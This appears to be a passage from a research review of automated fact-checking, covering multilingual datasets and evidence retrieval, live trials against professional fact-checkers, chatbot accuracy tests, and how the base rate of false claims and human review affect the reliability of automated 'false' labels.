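Most multilingual datasets leave out the search for evidence. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) pairs claims from fact-checking sites with news stories from a search engine, so a system only has to give the verdict. It contains 31,189 claims, according to *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025). *XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) translates FEVER's claims along with their evidence. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) collects claims about images and supplies web pages found by reverse image search. Of these four datasets, only *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and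 colleagues, 2026), which covers ten African languages and English, also scores how well systems find evidence.

Other datasets test only claim matching, in which a system looks for an existing fact-check that fits a new post. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on one such dataset, MultiClaim.

The annual CheckThat! competition covers several steps in fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for 2026. One reuses numerical claims from the 2025 edition, with new test sets, and supplies evidence for them. In another, systems must find the scientific paper that a social media post mentions without a link. The last, writing a full fact-checking article, is in English only. None of the three scores the open-ended search for evidence that AVeriTeC requires.

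| Dataset | Languages | Size | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Fact | 25, without English | 31,189 claims | Give a verdict from supplied search results |
| XFEVER | 6, translated from English | FEVER's claims | Give a verdict from translated evidence |
| M4FC | 10 | 6,980 claims, 4,982 images | Six image-checking tasks, including a verdict |
| AfrIFact | 10 African languages and English | 18,256 claims | Find documents and evidence, give a verdict |
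| MultiClaim | Posts in 27 | 205,751 checked claims, 28,092 posts | Match a post to an existing fact-check |
| SemEval-2025 Task 7 (test) | Posts in 14 | 272,447 checked claims, 8,276 posts | Match a post to an existing fact-check |
| CheckThat! 2026, numerical claims | English, Spanish, Arabic | 14,068 claims | Rank lines of reasoning and give a verdict |
| CheckThat! 2026, science posts | English, German, French | About 1,500 new pairs each in German and French | Find the paper a post refers to |

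### Matching a claim with text in another language

Systems are already good at claim matching. In the SemEval competition, a system succeeded if at least one of its ten suggestions was a correct fact-check. The winning team succeeded for 96% of posts when the fact-checks were in the same language as the post, and for 86% when they could be in a different language. But more than a third of the pairs in the second test were in the same language, and 69% of the rest linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check. The 86% is therefore weak evidence of how well systems match other language pairs, such as a Turkish post and an Arabic fact-check.

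The scores also can't be compared between languages. The winner scored 99% in Thai and 92% in English, but it had to search only 583 fact-checks in Thai, compared with 145,287 in English. Systems generally did worse on Polish and Turkish, which were absent from the training data, and Peng and colleagues conclude that such languages are still a big challenge. That conclusion is doubtful, because the winner did better on Polish and Turkish than on English. An embedding model that the organisers had not trained for the task also got its lowest score on Polish, so the Polish posts may simply be harder.

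Translating the texts into English made almost no difference. Of two leading teams, one translated all the texts and the other used the originals, and both succeeded for 93.8% of posts in the same-language test. In the cross-language test, the team that used the originals did slightly better, with 82.5% to the other's 81.0%. In the original MultiClaim study, English models with translated text had done better than multilingual models, so multilingual models have caught up. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) reports that a multilingual model using the original text in 20 languages did better than English models using translations. Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, tested 283 language combinations and got the best results by having a language model rerank the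 candidates.

Finding new evidence is harder than finding an existing fact-check, because a fact-check usually repeats the claim and other evidence may not. For AfrIFact's health section, translators put the same World Health Organization documents and the same 848 claims into all ten African languages, so missing documents cannot explain differences between the languages. Azime and colleagues scored the search from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document ranked closer to the top. When the claims and documents were in the same language, the best embedding model scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 in the African languages, ranging from 0.31 in Yoruba to 0.52 in Swahili.

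The researchers then put the documents in all 11 languages into one collection and counted every translation of the right document as relevant. The same model's scores fell to 0.23 for English claims and 0.11 for African ones. Part of this drop comes from testing for every copy when a fact-checker needs only one. A search that ranked the copy in the claim's language first and found no others would score only 0.22. But if the model had found the copy in each African claim's own language as well as before and no others, it would have scored about 0.09 (0.42 × 0.22), close to its actual 0.11. It would therefore probably miss the evidence on a Yoruba claim if that evidence existed only in English. AfriE5, a model trained for African languages, scored twice as high on the African claims, at 0.22, so better training can solve some of this problem.

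Some of the measured gap may come from the dataset rather than the models. In another test, systems had to find the evidence sentences within a single health document. BM25, a keyword formula that is not trained on any language, scored 0.78 in English but averaged 0.38 in the African languages. The likely reason is that annotators wrote the English claims while reading the documents and reused their words, whereas translators may have chosen different words for the claim and the document. In AfrIFact's other section, native speakers wrote claims in their own language from Wikipedia and news articles. There, BM25 averaged 0.54 in the African languages, higher than any of the embedding models.

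### Searching in Urdu or in English translation

Ahmad and colleagues compared searching for evidence in Urdu with searching in English. They used GPT-4o to translate claims from English datasets into Urdu, and native speakers corrected the translations. One version of their system searched Google in Urdu, while another translated its queries into English, searched with those, and translated the results back into Urdu. The verdict model read Urdu in both versions, so the difference in their performance comes mainly from the documents retrieved, apart from any translation errors.

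The accuracy figures below follow from the recall that Ahmad and colleagues report for true and false claims.

| Claims and verdict model | Urdu search | English search | Always answering "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA (233 claims), GPT-4o | 63% | 71% | 76% |
| FacTool-QA, GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 63% | 76% |
| BingCheck (142 claims), GPT-4o | 54% | 59% | 70% |
| BingCheck, GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 65% | 70% |

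Searching in English raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points in all four comparisons. On BingCheck, GPT-4o recognised more of the true claims with English search (55%, up from 41%) but caught fewer of the false ones (67%, down from 86%). Even with English evidence, both models rejected so many true claims that they did worse than a program that always answers "true".

Ahmad and colleagues also examined 60 errors from each version. Missing or poor evidence caused 29 errors with Urdu search and 20 with English search, while faulty reasoning caused 16 and 15 respectively. Better documents therefore reduced evidence errors but had little effect on reasoning errors.

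English search increased the cost of running GPT-4o by about 70%. To save money, the researchers tried running the English search only when the Urdu search returned fewer than five results. With this rule, GPT-4o was right about 63% of the time on FacTool-QA, no better than with Urdu search alone. The number of results is evidently a poor sign of whether they contain the evidence needed for a verdict.

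The claims probably favoured English, because they came from English datasets and mostly concerned general world knowledge, which English websites cover well. For a claim about a local election in Pakistan, the best source could be an Urdu newspaper. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes a system that allows for this by adding up to two languages to its search, such as Malay or Mandarin for a claim about Singapore. In *Portuguese Automated Fact-checking*, Gomes, Garcia and Galvão Filho (2025) found that adding web evidence generally helped to detect misinformation in Portuguese, but the benefit varied, partly because false stories online reinforce one another.

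### Reading the same document in different languages

AfrIFact's health claims can also show how well verdict models read each language, because every model received the document along with the claim. The models chose between supported, refuted and not enough information, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table gives their accuracy when they received no worked examples, and the amount of text in each language in a large web collection.

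| Language | Web text | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 88% | 80% |
| Swahili | 2,400 MB | 85% | 74% |
| Hausa | 630 MB | 83% | 68% |
| Amharic | 509 MB | 87% | 72% |
| Yoruba | 239 MB | 82% | 45% |
| Twi | 25 MB | 79% | 44% |
| Wolof | 5 MB | 77% | 45% |
| Average of all ten African languages | – | 83% | 61% |

GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, was about 6 points less accurate in the African languages than in English. The gap was 19 points for Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5.2, because Azime and colleagues used their best prompt for it and averaged three prompts for Gemma, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the gaps. GPT-5.2 also tended to do better in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.77 across the ten languages). Translation errors may account for some of GPT-5.2's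 6-point gap.

GPT-5.2's gap was 18 points on the claims from Wikipedia and news. But those claims differ from language to language, and some sets may be harder than others. For instance, the model judged 92% of the Twi claims correctly, although Twi was one of its two worst languages on the health claims. The 6-point gap is therefore the better estimate of the effect of language.

A model may score poorly in a language it can read. Without examples, AfriqueQwen-14B, which its developers adapted for African languages, got only about a third of the health claims right, and it did no better in English. With three worked examples and the evidence sentences marked, it reached 77% in the African languages and 92% in English. Its low scores without examples apparently came from misunderstanding the task, which hid the gap between languages.

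Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found much larger gaps with two small models from 2024. The evidence was each claim's published fact-check, without any sentences that gave away the verdict. The table includes results for the same Greek and Romanian claims after machine translation into English.

| Claims (190 per language) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
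|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Translation helped Llama far more than Qwen, which was already better at Greek and Romanian. This suggests that translating first is most useful when the verdict model handles the original language poorly. But the percentages are a crude measure of fact-checking, because no claims were labelled supported and most were labelled refuted. As Shah acknowledges, accuracy therefore largely reflects how often a model answers "refuted".

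Translating the training data may be less effective than translating the claim. *FactNet* (2026) compares two ways of training a model for seven of X-Fact's languages, including Arabic and Hindi. One model was trained on claims in ten widely used languages, and the other on machine translations of those claims into the test language. The model trained on the untranslated claims scored 6 to 9 macro-F1 points higher in all seven languages.

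The gap between English and other languages is generally smaller in larger models. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a test of eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. AUROC was 0.046 higher in English on average, but 0.116 and 0.130 higher for the two smallest models. A correction method called RoSh closed three quarters of the average gap, and the whole gap for two of the larger models. Of the claims that models judged correctly in English, they still misjudged 12.3% in another language after the correction, compared with 15.7% before it.

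A small model trained for the task can outperform much larger general-purpose models. On X-Fact, Shcharbakova and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 57.7% with XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters. The best of the general-purpose models they tried, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, scored 16.9%. A model that gave every claim the same one of X-Fact's seven labels would score at most 14%, so the larger models could barely tell the labels apart. XLM-R's result is a clear improvement on the roughly 40% that Gupta and Srikumar reported in 2021.

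These studies used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and the gaps in reading may have narrowed since. A better verdict model would help less with missing or poor evidence, which caused nearly half of the Urdu-search errors that Ahmad and colleagues examined.

### Whether automatic scores work outside English

Both the tests of Ev2R against human ratings and the human evaluations in the three recent competitions used English evidence. The AfrIFact and UrduFactCheck studies contain no comparable ratings. Azime and colleagues scored searches against sentences annotators had marked, and Ahmad and colleagues looked at the evidence only to classify errors. It is therefore uncertain whether an evidence score of 0.6 means the same in Yoruba as in English.

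Research on tasks other than fact-checking gives reason for caution. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu tested whether five scoring models gave the same judgement on the same material in 25 languages. Consistency was low, with an average Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that it was even lower in low-resource languages, including for a model trained to be multilingual. Because kappa here measures consistency between languages, a model could score badly and still agree with people in English.

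A scoring model's agreement with human raters also varies by task and language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between a scoring model and human raters was 0.49 for choosing the better of two answers and 0.31 for rating a single answer. Agreement was particularly low in Bengali. The model's ranking of systems was closer to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.76. The review also covers research that used a scoring model in several languages without any human check.

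Shah's study comes closer to fact-checking, although it scored the explanations for verdicts and not the evidence. Shah rated 60 explanations, and these ratings correlated at 0.82 and 0.88 with those of two scoring models. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because they pool four languages with only 15 explanations each. Shah and the models all gave Romanian explanations much lower marks than English ones, which produces a high correlation even if they disagree about which Romanian explanations are better.

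An unvalidated score could show a gap between languages where none exists. Suppose a system finds both reference facts for every claim in English and Yoruba, but the scoring model recognises a matching fact 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Yoruba. Under the 2025 AVeriTeC rule, which requires both facts, the evidence would pass for 81% of the English claims and 49% of the Yoruba ones. Under the 2026 rule, which requires only one, the figures would be 99% and 91%. Native speakers could reveal such an error by rating a sample of the evidence in each language, as the competition teams did in English.

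## Tests on new claims and against professional fact-checkers

A claim only hours old has no published fact-check that could leak into the search results, and no knowledge store collected for it. It also has no label, so the quickest way to test a system's verdict is to have professional fact-checkers judge the same claim. Such tests are rare and small because they are expensive and nobody can repeat them later under the same conditions.

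### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Its system, RealTiCheck, checks claims from the past 24 hours. Few earlier systems had been tested on claims this recent, and most needed specially trained models or handled only part of the task.

RealTiCheck combines web search with language models, which do only narrow, well-defined tasks. In outline, it works like this:

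1. It searches the web for news related to the claim.
2. It filters the results, keeping only relevant documents, only mainstream news, or only documents that meet both conditions.
3. It assesses whether each piece of evidence supports the claim.
4. It combines these assessments into one verdict, supported or not supported.

On benchmark data, filtering for mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, filtering for relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and using both filters improved it by 19.1%. A 19.1% improvement would raise a score of 0.68 to 0.81, the macro-F1 that the pipeline achieved. The relevance filter probably helps most because irrelevant text can mislead a verdict model, as it seems to have done on the ClimateCheck claims.

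The news filter has a weakness that benchmark data may not reveal. Newspapers may take a day or more to report an event, and they seldom report that something did not happen. If no mainstream outlet has covered a claim yet, RealTiCheck has no evidence to support it, so a true story that only a local website has reported can get the same verdict as a fabrication.

In the final step, the system calls a claim supported if the share of evidence supporting it reaches a set threshold. Suppose the search finds eight relevant articles, of which three confirm the claim and five cover the same event without mentioning the claim. The claim passes at a threshold of 25% but fails at 75% or under a majority vote. Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that majority voting often did worse than a well-chosen threshold. This may be because early articles about an event often leave out the detail being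 checked, and a majority vote counts those articles against the claim.

For the live trial, the researchers hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days. The fact-checkers judged 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time.

| Claims | Measure for the verdict "supported" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All, 75% threshold | Precision | 0.88 |
| All, 25% threshold | F1 | 0.83 |
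| Those on which the fact-checkers were unanimous | F1 | 0.87 |

A precision of 0.88 means that the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. The figure is uncertain because the sample is small. If the system called 80 claims supported, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.79 to 0.93.

Disagreement among the fact-checkers seems to explain only a small part of the system's errors. On the claims where they were unanimous, F1 was 0.87, just 0.04 higher than the best balanced result for all claims, and those claims were probably also easier. An F1 of 0.87 could mean, for instance, that the system missed 13% of the supported claims and that 13% of its "supported" verdicts were wrong.

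The trial measured how often RealTiCheck agreed with experts on the first day, which may differ from how often it was right. If RealTiCheck and a fact-checker both found no support for a rumour in the morning and it was confirmed that evening, the trial would still count RealTiCheck's verdict as correct. Checking the 174 claims again after a month would show how often the system and the experts had both been wrong.

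Developers can set the threshold to suit the task. Arya and colleagues suggest minimising false positives in routine operation and maximising recall during high-stakes events. The second suggestion is questionable if recall means the share of supported claims that the system recognises, as it does in their other results. With a low threshold, the system recognises more true claims but also accepts more false ones, which is a poor choice during an election if the aim is to catch falsehoods.

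According to pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen*, a German-language news item from December 2026, the tool should free fact-checkers to focus on claims that need more judgement and experience. To do that, it has to identify those claims in advance, but the researchers identified the unanimous cases only after people had judged them. A newsroom might instead use the share of supporting evidence, accepting the system's verdict when more than 75% or less than 25% of the evidence supports a claim and giving the rest to a person. The time saved would depend on how many claims fall between those thresholds.

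### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

Many people check a new claim by asking a general-purpose chatbot. In an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models replied with misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* later described the result as "dozens of major errors".

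Asking both before and after Full Fact published its article helps to separate errors caused by a lack of evidence from errors in finding or using it. Before publication, there may have been nothing online that refuted the claim, and a careful system would have said it could not tell. Afterwards, a refutation was on a well-known organisation's website, so a chatbot that still repeated the claim had either failed to find the article, perhaps because search engines had not yet indexed it, or found it and not used it properly.

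"Dozens" of errors could mean a high or low error rate, depending on the number of answers. Thirty-six errors would be 36% of 100 answers but 4% of 900. A test made up of false claims also cannot measure how often a chatbot wrongly rejects true ones, and such rejections were a serious problem for the Urdu systems.

Full Fact then set up a regular test, first reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026). The team put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. For this report, they annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation.

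The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can be accurate in only some of the four nations, which a single true-or-false label would not record.

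Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, although the report's title refers to answers that change from one day to the next. In one case, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Rare failures still matter to people who ask repeatedly. If a chatbot has a 10% chance of being wrong on any given day, independently of other days, someone who asks it a question every day for a week has a 52% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. An ordinary benchmark run, which asks each question once, would show only an average accuracy of about 90%.

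Verdicts will probably vary somewhat from day to day, since even identical requests can produce different ones. A public chatbot may also get different search results each day, and its developer may have updated it. Full Fact's daily questions measure the combined effect, which is what users experience, but it is hard to tell from them which of these caused a particular change.

Each model answered only 22 questions, repeated daily for ten weeks, which gives about 70 answers per question. A model that has learned an outdated benefit rate may repeat the error 70 times. The test is therefore much better at showing how stable an answer is than at estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general.

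The August and October tests asked different kinds of questions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Official websites usually explain voter ID and asylum support, whereas a false story may have no source except a fake image. Good answers to the October questions are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can deal with a new rumour. They are consistent with a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained almost exactly as much knowledge as people who used internet search.

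### One night's work on 82 photographs

Mike Caulfield's *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) gives the most optimistic account. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, tuned a fact-checking agent on a couple of hundred examples, then ran it overnight on 82 new photos from X, some authentic and some fake. By morning it had nearly finished a written, sourced check of every photo.

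One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said they had first met about two years earlier. It also identified Xbox copies on the shelf behind the children and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not reach North American shops until June 2005. It concluded that the shopping trip was fabricated and that the distorted lettering on the boxes suggested the image was AI-generated.

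There is some independent confirmation that the agent was right about this photo. The image carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks AI-generated pictures. The agent could not read the watermark and reached its conclusion by other means.

Another photo showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a genuine photograph from February 2023, taken on a film set in Melbourne, in which Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent matched the two pictures by the paper in his hand, a white car and the pattern on a wall. A verdict of "fake" alone would have been correct but less informative, because the original shows where the false picture came from.

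Caulfield read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but did not count errors. Nobody else reviewed them, and nobody had recorded the right answers beforehand. The published examples are the ones that impressed their builder most. The account therefore shows that an agent can do some excellent work unattended, but not how often the agent called a real photo fake or missed a fake one.

Reading a finished check is also a weaker test than doing the check independently. A reviewer can mistake a well-written check with several links for a correct one, just as a rater in 2024 gave full marks to wrong figures for teachers' salaries. If each of the 82 checks had four sources, a reviewer would have to open 328 sources to verify everything.

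Even if a careful reviewer had found no errors in any of the 82 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the agent would make about three mistakes every night.

Many of the checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or a similar photo. Caulfield rightly considers this valuable, since people often spend an hour on a claim before discovering that someone has already checked it. But finding an older fact-check is easier than investigating something new, and the account does not separate the two. In a useful follow-up, two fact-checkers would judge the photos without seeing the agent's work and then compare results, with recycled photos counted separately.

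The bold prediction that follows is that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that works in batches. The 82 checks make that plausible for photographs on social media, where finding an earlier version is often most of the work. They do not support removing human supervision, and Caulfield says the output needs human validation.

### How the live results compare with benchmark scores

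RealTiCheck's live F1 of 0.83 cannot be compared directly with its benchmark macro-F1 of 0.81, because macro-F1 covers both verdicts and the live figure covers only "supported". How the two compare depends on how many of the 174 claims were supported. The table shows three possibilities, assuming a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.85 for supported claims, which together give an F1 of 0.83.

| Supported claims out of 174 | F1, "not supported" | Macro-F1 | F1 for "supported" if the answer were always "supported" |
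|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 130 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

If half of the new claims were supported, RealTiCheck would have done about as well on them as on the benchmark. If three quarters were supported, it would have done much worse, and always answering "supported" would have beaten its live F1. The posts that X users asked Grok to check were split roughly evenly between true and false, but claims chosen for a study of misinformation could have a different balance.

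The number of possible verdicts also matters, and RealTiCheck chooses between two. Sahitaj and colleagues also got a macro-F1 of 0.81 with two verdicts on PolitiFact claims, but only 0.42 with five. *ClaimCheck*, which also searches the web, labelled 76.4% of AVeriTeC claims correctly with four verdicts, about 15 points more than always answering "refuted" would have scored. These results don't show how well RealTiCheck would separate false claims from unproven ones, a distinction that many systems get wrong.

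Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an even stricter test. Researchers asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, choosing among six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled. Some of their errors must come from the labels, since human fact-checkers also disagree about neighbouring ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false". The claims covered 18 years, so many of the published ratings were probably in the models' training data, but this was evidently not enough for the models to predict them well. Curated evidence helped, but none exists for a new claim until somebody collects it.

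The closest benchmark to Full Fact's chatbot tests is He and colleagues' test of six models with access to Google. On claims whose facts the models were less likely to know already, the best macro-F1 was about 0.53. Full Fact did not use that measure, but a score that low is consistent with the errors it found in August. The score is also far below RealTiCheck's 0.81. RealTiCheck's filters may explain part of the gap, but the models in He and colleagues' study also had more verdicts to choose from and checked different claims.

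Caulfield's agent has no benchmark score. The natural comparison is AVerImaTeC, which also consists of claims with pictures. Its 2026 winner scored 0.55, but this doesn't show that the agent is better. AVerImaTeC requires evidence like the annotator's, and few annotators would think to look up the release date of an Xbox game. The *San Andreas* check might therefore fail on evidence, although a human reader would find it convincing. Running the agent on AVerImaTeC and having people rate its evidence would show how much of its apparent advantage is a real difference in ability.

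### What fact-checkers need from a tool

Professional fact-checkers have to show readers where a verdict comes from. Arya and colleagues describe how they consult primary sources, such as government reports and official statistics, and interview experts. A verdict on US emissions should link to the emissions table. Evidence recall scores only the facts, so a system gets the same credit for quoting the figure from a Reddit comment as from the table. RealTiCheck's best benchmark result came from mainstream news, which is a sensible choice on the first day but usually a secondary source.

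Some recent evaluations do assess sources. Full Fact treats attribution as part of transparency and found that models were inconsistent in providing it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) evaluates AI answers to US election questions for accuracy, sourcing and gaps between languages.

Speed matters too, because a professional can take hours or days to reach a verdict, and a false claim may spread much faster. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) compared systems on accuracy, running time, and the cost of searches and model calls. Fact-checkers most want to catch false claims, but the paper found that the systems struggled to detect them, possibly because they tended to return invalid evidence for such claims.

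New claims also involve a trade-off between speed and evidence, because fewer articles are available after an hour than after a day. A live trial could run the system on each claim after 1, 6 and 24 hours and report its accuracy each time. A newsroom could use these results, which a benchmark with a fixed set of documents cannot provide, to decide how long to wait.

A fact-checker sometimes has to publish nothing because the evidence is too thin. Benchmarks give little credit for this decision because so few of their claims are labelled "not enough evidence". Refusing to answer is a different skill. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* analysed 300 answers from three chatbots before the 2024 UK election and found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer election questions, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. A chatbot that avoids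 a whole subject cannot mislead anyone about it, but it also withholds facts that are easy to confirm.

*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) reports interviews with eight members of fact-checking teams at two organisations. The researchers found significant differences in how people carried out checks and in the role of collaboration, and concluded that tools need to accommodate these differences. Eight people are too few to describe the profession, but the differences among them show that fact-checkers do not all follow one procedure that could be automated, which makes it hard to build one tool for everyone.

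Someone first has to choose which claims to check. Benchmarks don't test this step, because their claims come from published fact-checks. Fact-checkers often choose without a formal process, and their selections overlap little. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that Snopes and PolitiFact matched on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022. Lee and colleagues found that the two rarely contradict each other when they check the same claim. Automating more verdicts on claims already chosen for checking would not address the false claims that nobody selects.

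Finding those claims is difficult because most statements are not worth checking. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 statements in a day's speeches and broadcasts are worth checking. A tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will return 18 useful claims and 49 others. The tool would still help, because a fact-checker would have to read only 67 statements instead of 1,000.

Fact-checkers have wanted automated help for years. Experts in Abels's *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (2022) described tools that search political Twitter feeds, online media and transcripts of speeches for claims, match them with existing fact-checks, and measure how far misinformation has spread. They also named obstacles such as transcription errors, a shortage of existing fact-checks and a lack of money. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a newer tool that uses generative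 AI to pick out health claims in videos. Full Fact designed it to find claims worth checking and leaves the verdict to its fact-checkers.

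## What errors cost when automated verdicts reach the public

A fact-checker can discard a wrong verdict from a tool, but when a platform shows verdicts directly to its users, they see the mistakes too. The number of mistakes depends on both the system's accuracy and how many of the claims it checks are false. A system that does well on a benchmark where most claims are false can be wrong most of the time when it calls a post false in an ordinary feed, where false claims are rarer.

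### How often a "false" label is right

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and clears 90% of true ones. About 72% of claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test set are refuted, so 1,000 claims with that mix include 720 false ones. The checker labels 648 of these false, along with 28 of the 280 true claims, so 96% of its 676 "false" labels are right.

Now suppose only 5% of claims are false, as might be the case in an unfiltered feed. The same checker catches 45 of the 50 false claims but also labels 95 of the 950 true ones false. Only 45 of its 140 "false" labels, or 32%, are right. In general:

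share of "false" labels that are right = cp / (cp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

Here p is the share of claims that are false, c is the share of false claims the checker catches, and t is the share of true claims it clears.

The actual share of false or misleading posts varies widely between platforms. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers annotated posts from six platforms in four EU countries for a project described in Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. After weighting by exposure, they found false or misleading information in 25% of posts on TikTok, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn. The sample covered only topics of public interest, such as health and the war in Ukraine, so the shares for whole feeds are probably lower.

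| Claims checked | Share false | "False" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 AVeriTeC test set | 72% | 96% |
| Posts that X users asked Grok about (by Grok's own verdicts) | 48.6% | 89% |
| TikTok, topics of public interest | 25% | 75% |
| X, topics of public interest | 11% | 53% |
| Unfiltered feed (assumed) | 5% | 32% |
| LinkedIn, topics of public interest | 1% | 8% |

Catching more false claims would hardly improve the accuracy of "false" labels in the unfiltered feed. If a checker caught all 50 but still mislabelled 95 true claims, only 34% of its "false" labels would be correct. For 90% of those labels to be correct while it caught 45 false claims, it could mislabel only five of the 950 true claims, or about 0.5%.

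### Choosing claims, abstaining and human review

One remedy is to check only claims that somebody already doubts. If users flag 80% of the false claims in the unfiltered feed and 10% of the true ones, the checker receives 40 false claims and 95 true ones. It then labels as false 36 of the false claims and about 10 of the true ones, so 79% of its "false" labels are right. However, 14 false claims get through instead of 5. The calculation also assumes that users and the checker make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may misjudge a true story that sounds absurd.

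A checker can also abstain when its confidence is low. If that removes a third of its right "false" labels and 80% of its wrong ones, 30 right and 19 wrong labels remain, so 61% are right. If it abstained at random, the figure would stay at 32%. Abstention therefore helps only if the checker's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and the competition results on "not enough evidence" give little reason to expect this.

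Human review can help more if the reviewers really check the labels. A reviewer who approves 90% of the right labels and rejects 90% of the wrong ones would raise the share of labels that are right from 32% before review to 81% of those approved. A reviewer who approves as many right labels but rejects only half of the wrong ones would raise it to 46%.

What reviewers see affects how carefully they check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers were accurate, using a full reference document, passages found by keyword search, or a language model's explanation. With the passages, they did about as well as with the full document and worked faster. With the explanations, they also decided quickly, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate. A newsroom that wants its staff to check verdicts carefully should probably show them the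 source passages before the system's explanation. Links alone may not be enough, since *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which few people inspected the sources behind an AI's answer.

### What a verdict does to readers' beliefs

A wrong label does little harm if nobody believes it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how fact-checks affect people's judgements by showing 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the US. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

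ChatGPT, then running the GPT-3.5 model, labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about two. It did much worse on the true ones, labelling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, though that drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so its checks had little opportunity to increase belief in true headlines as the human checks did.

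ChatGPT's mistakes did affect what people believed. Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by 13 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, though the second figure is based on only two headlines. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began by saying that the event was possible, which may have made a false headline sound plausible.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, studied the same question with a much better system. Their chatbots used GPT-5.1 with live web search and labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones correctly. Across two studies, 705 people rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust.

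| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
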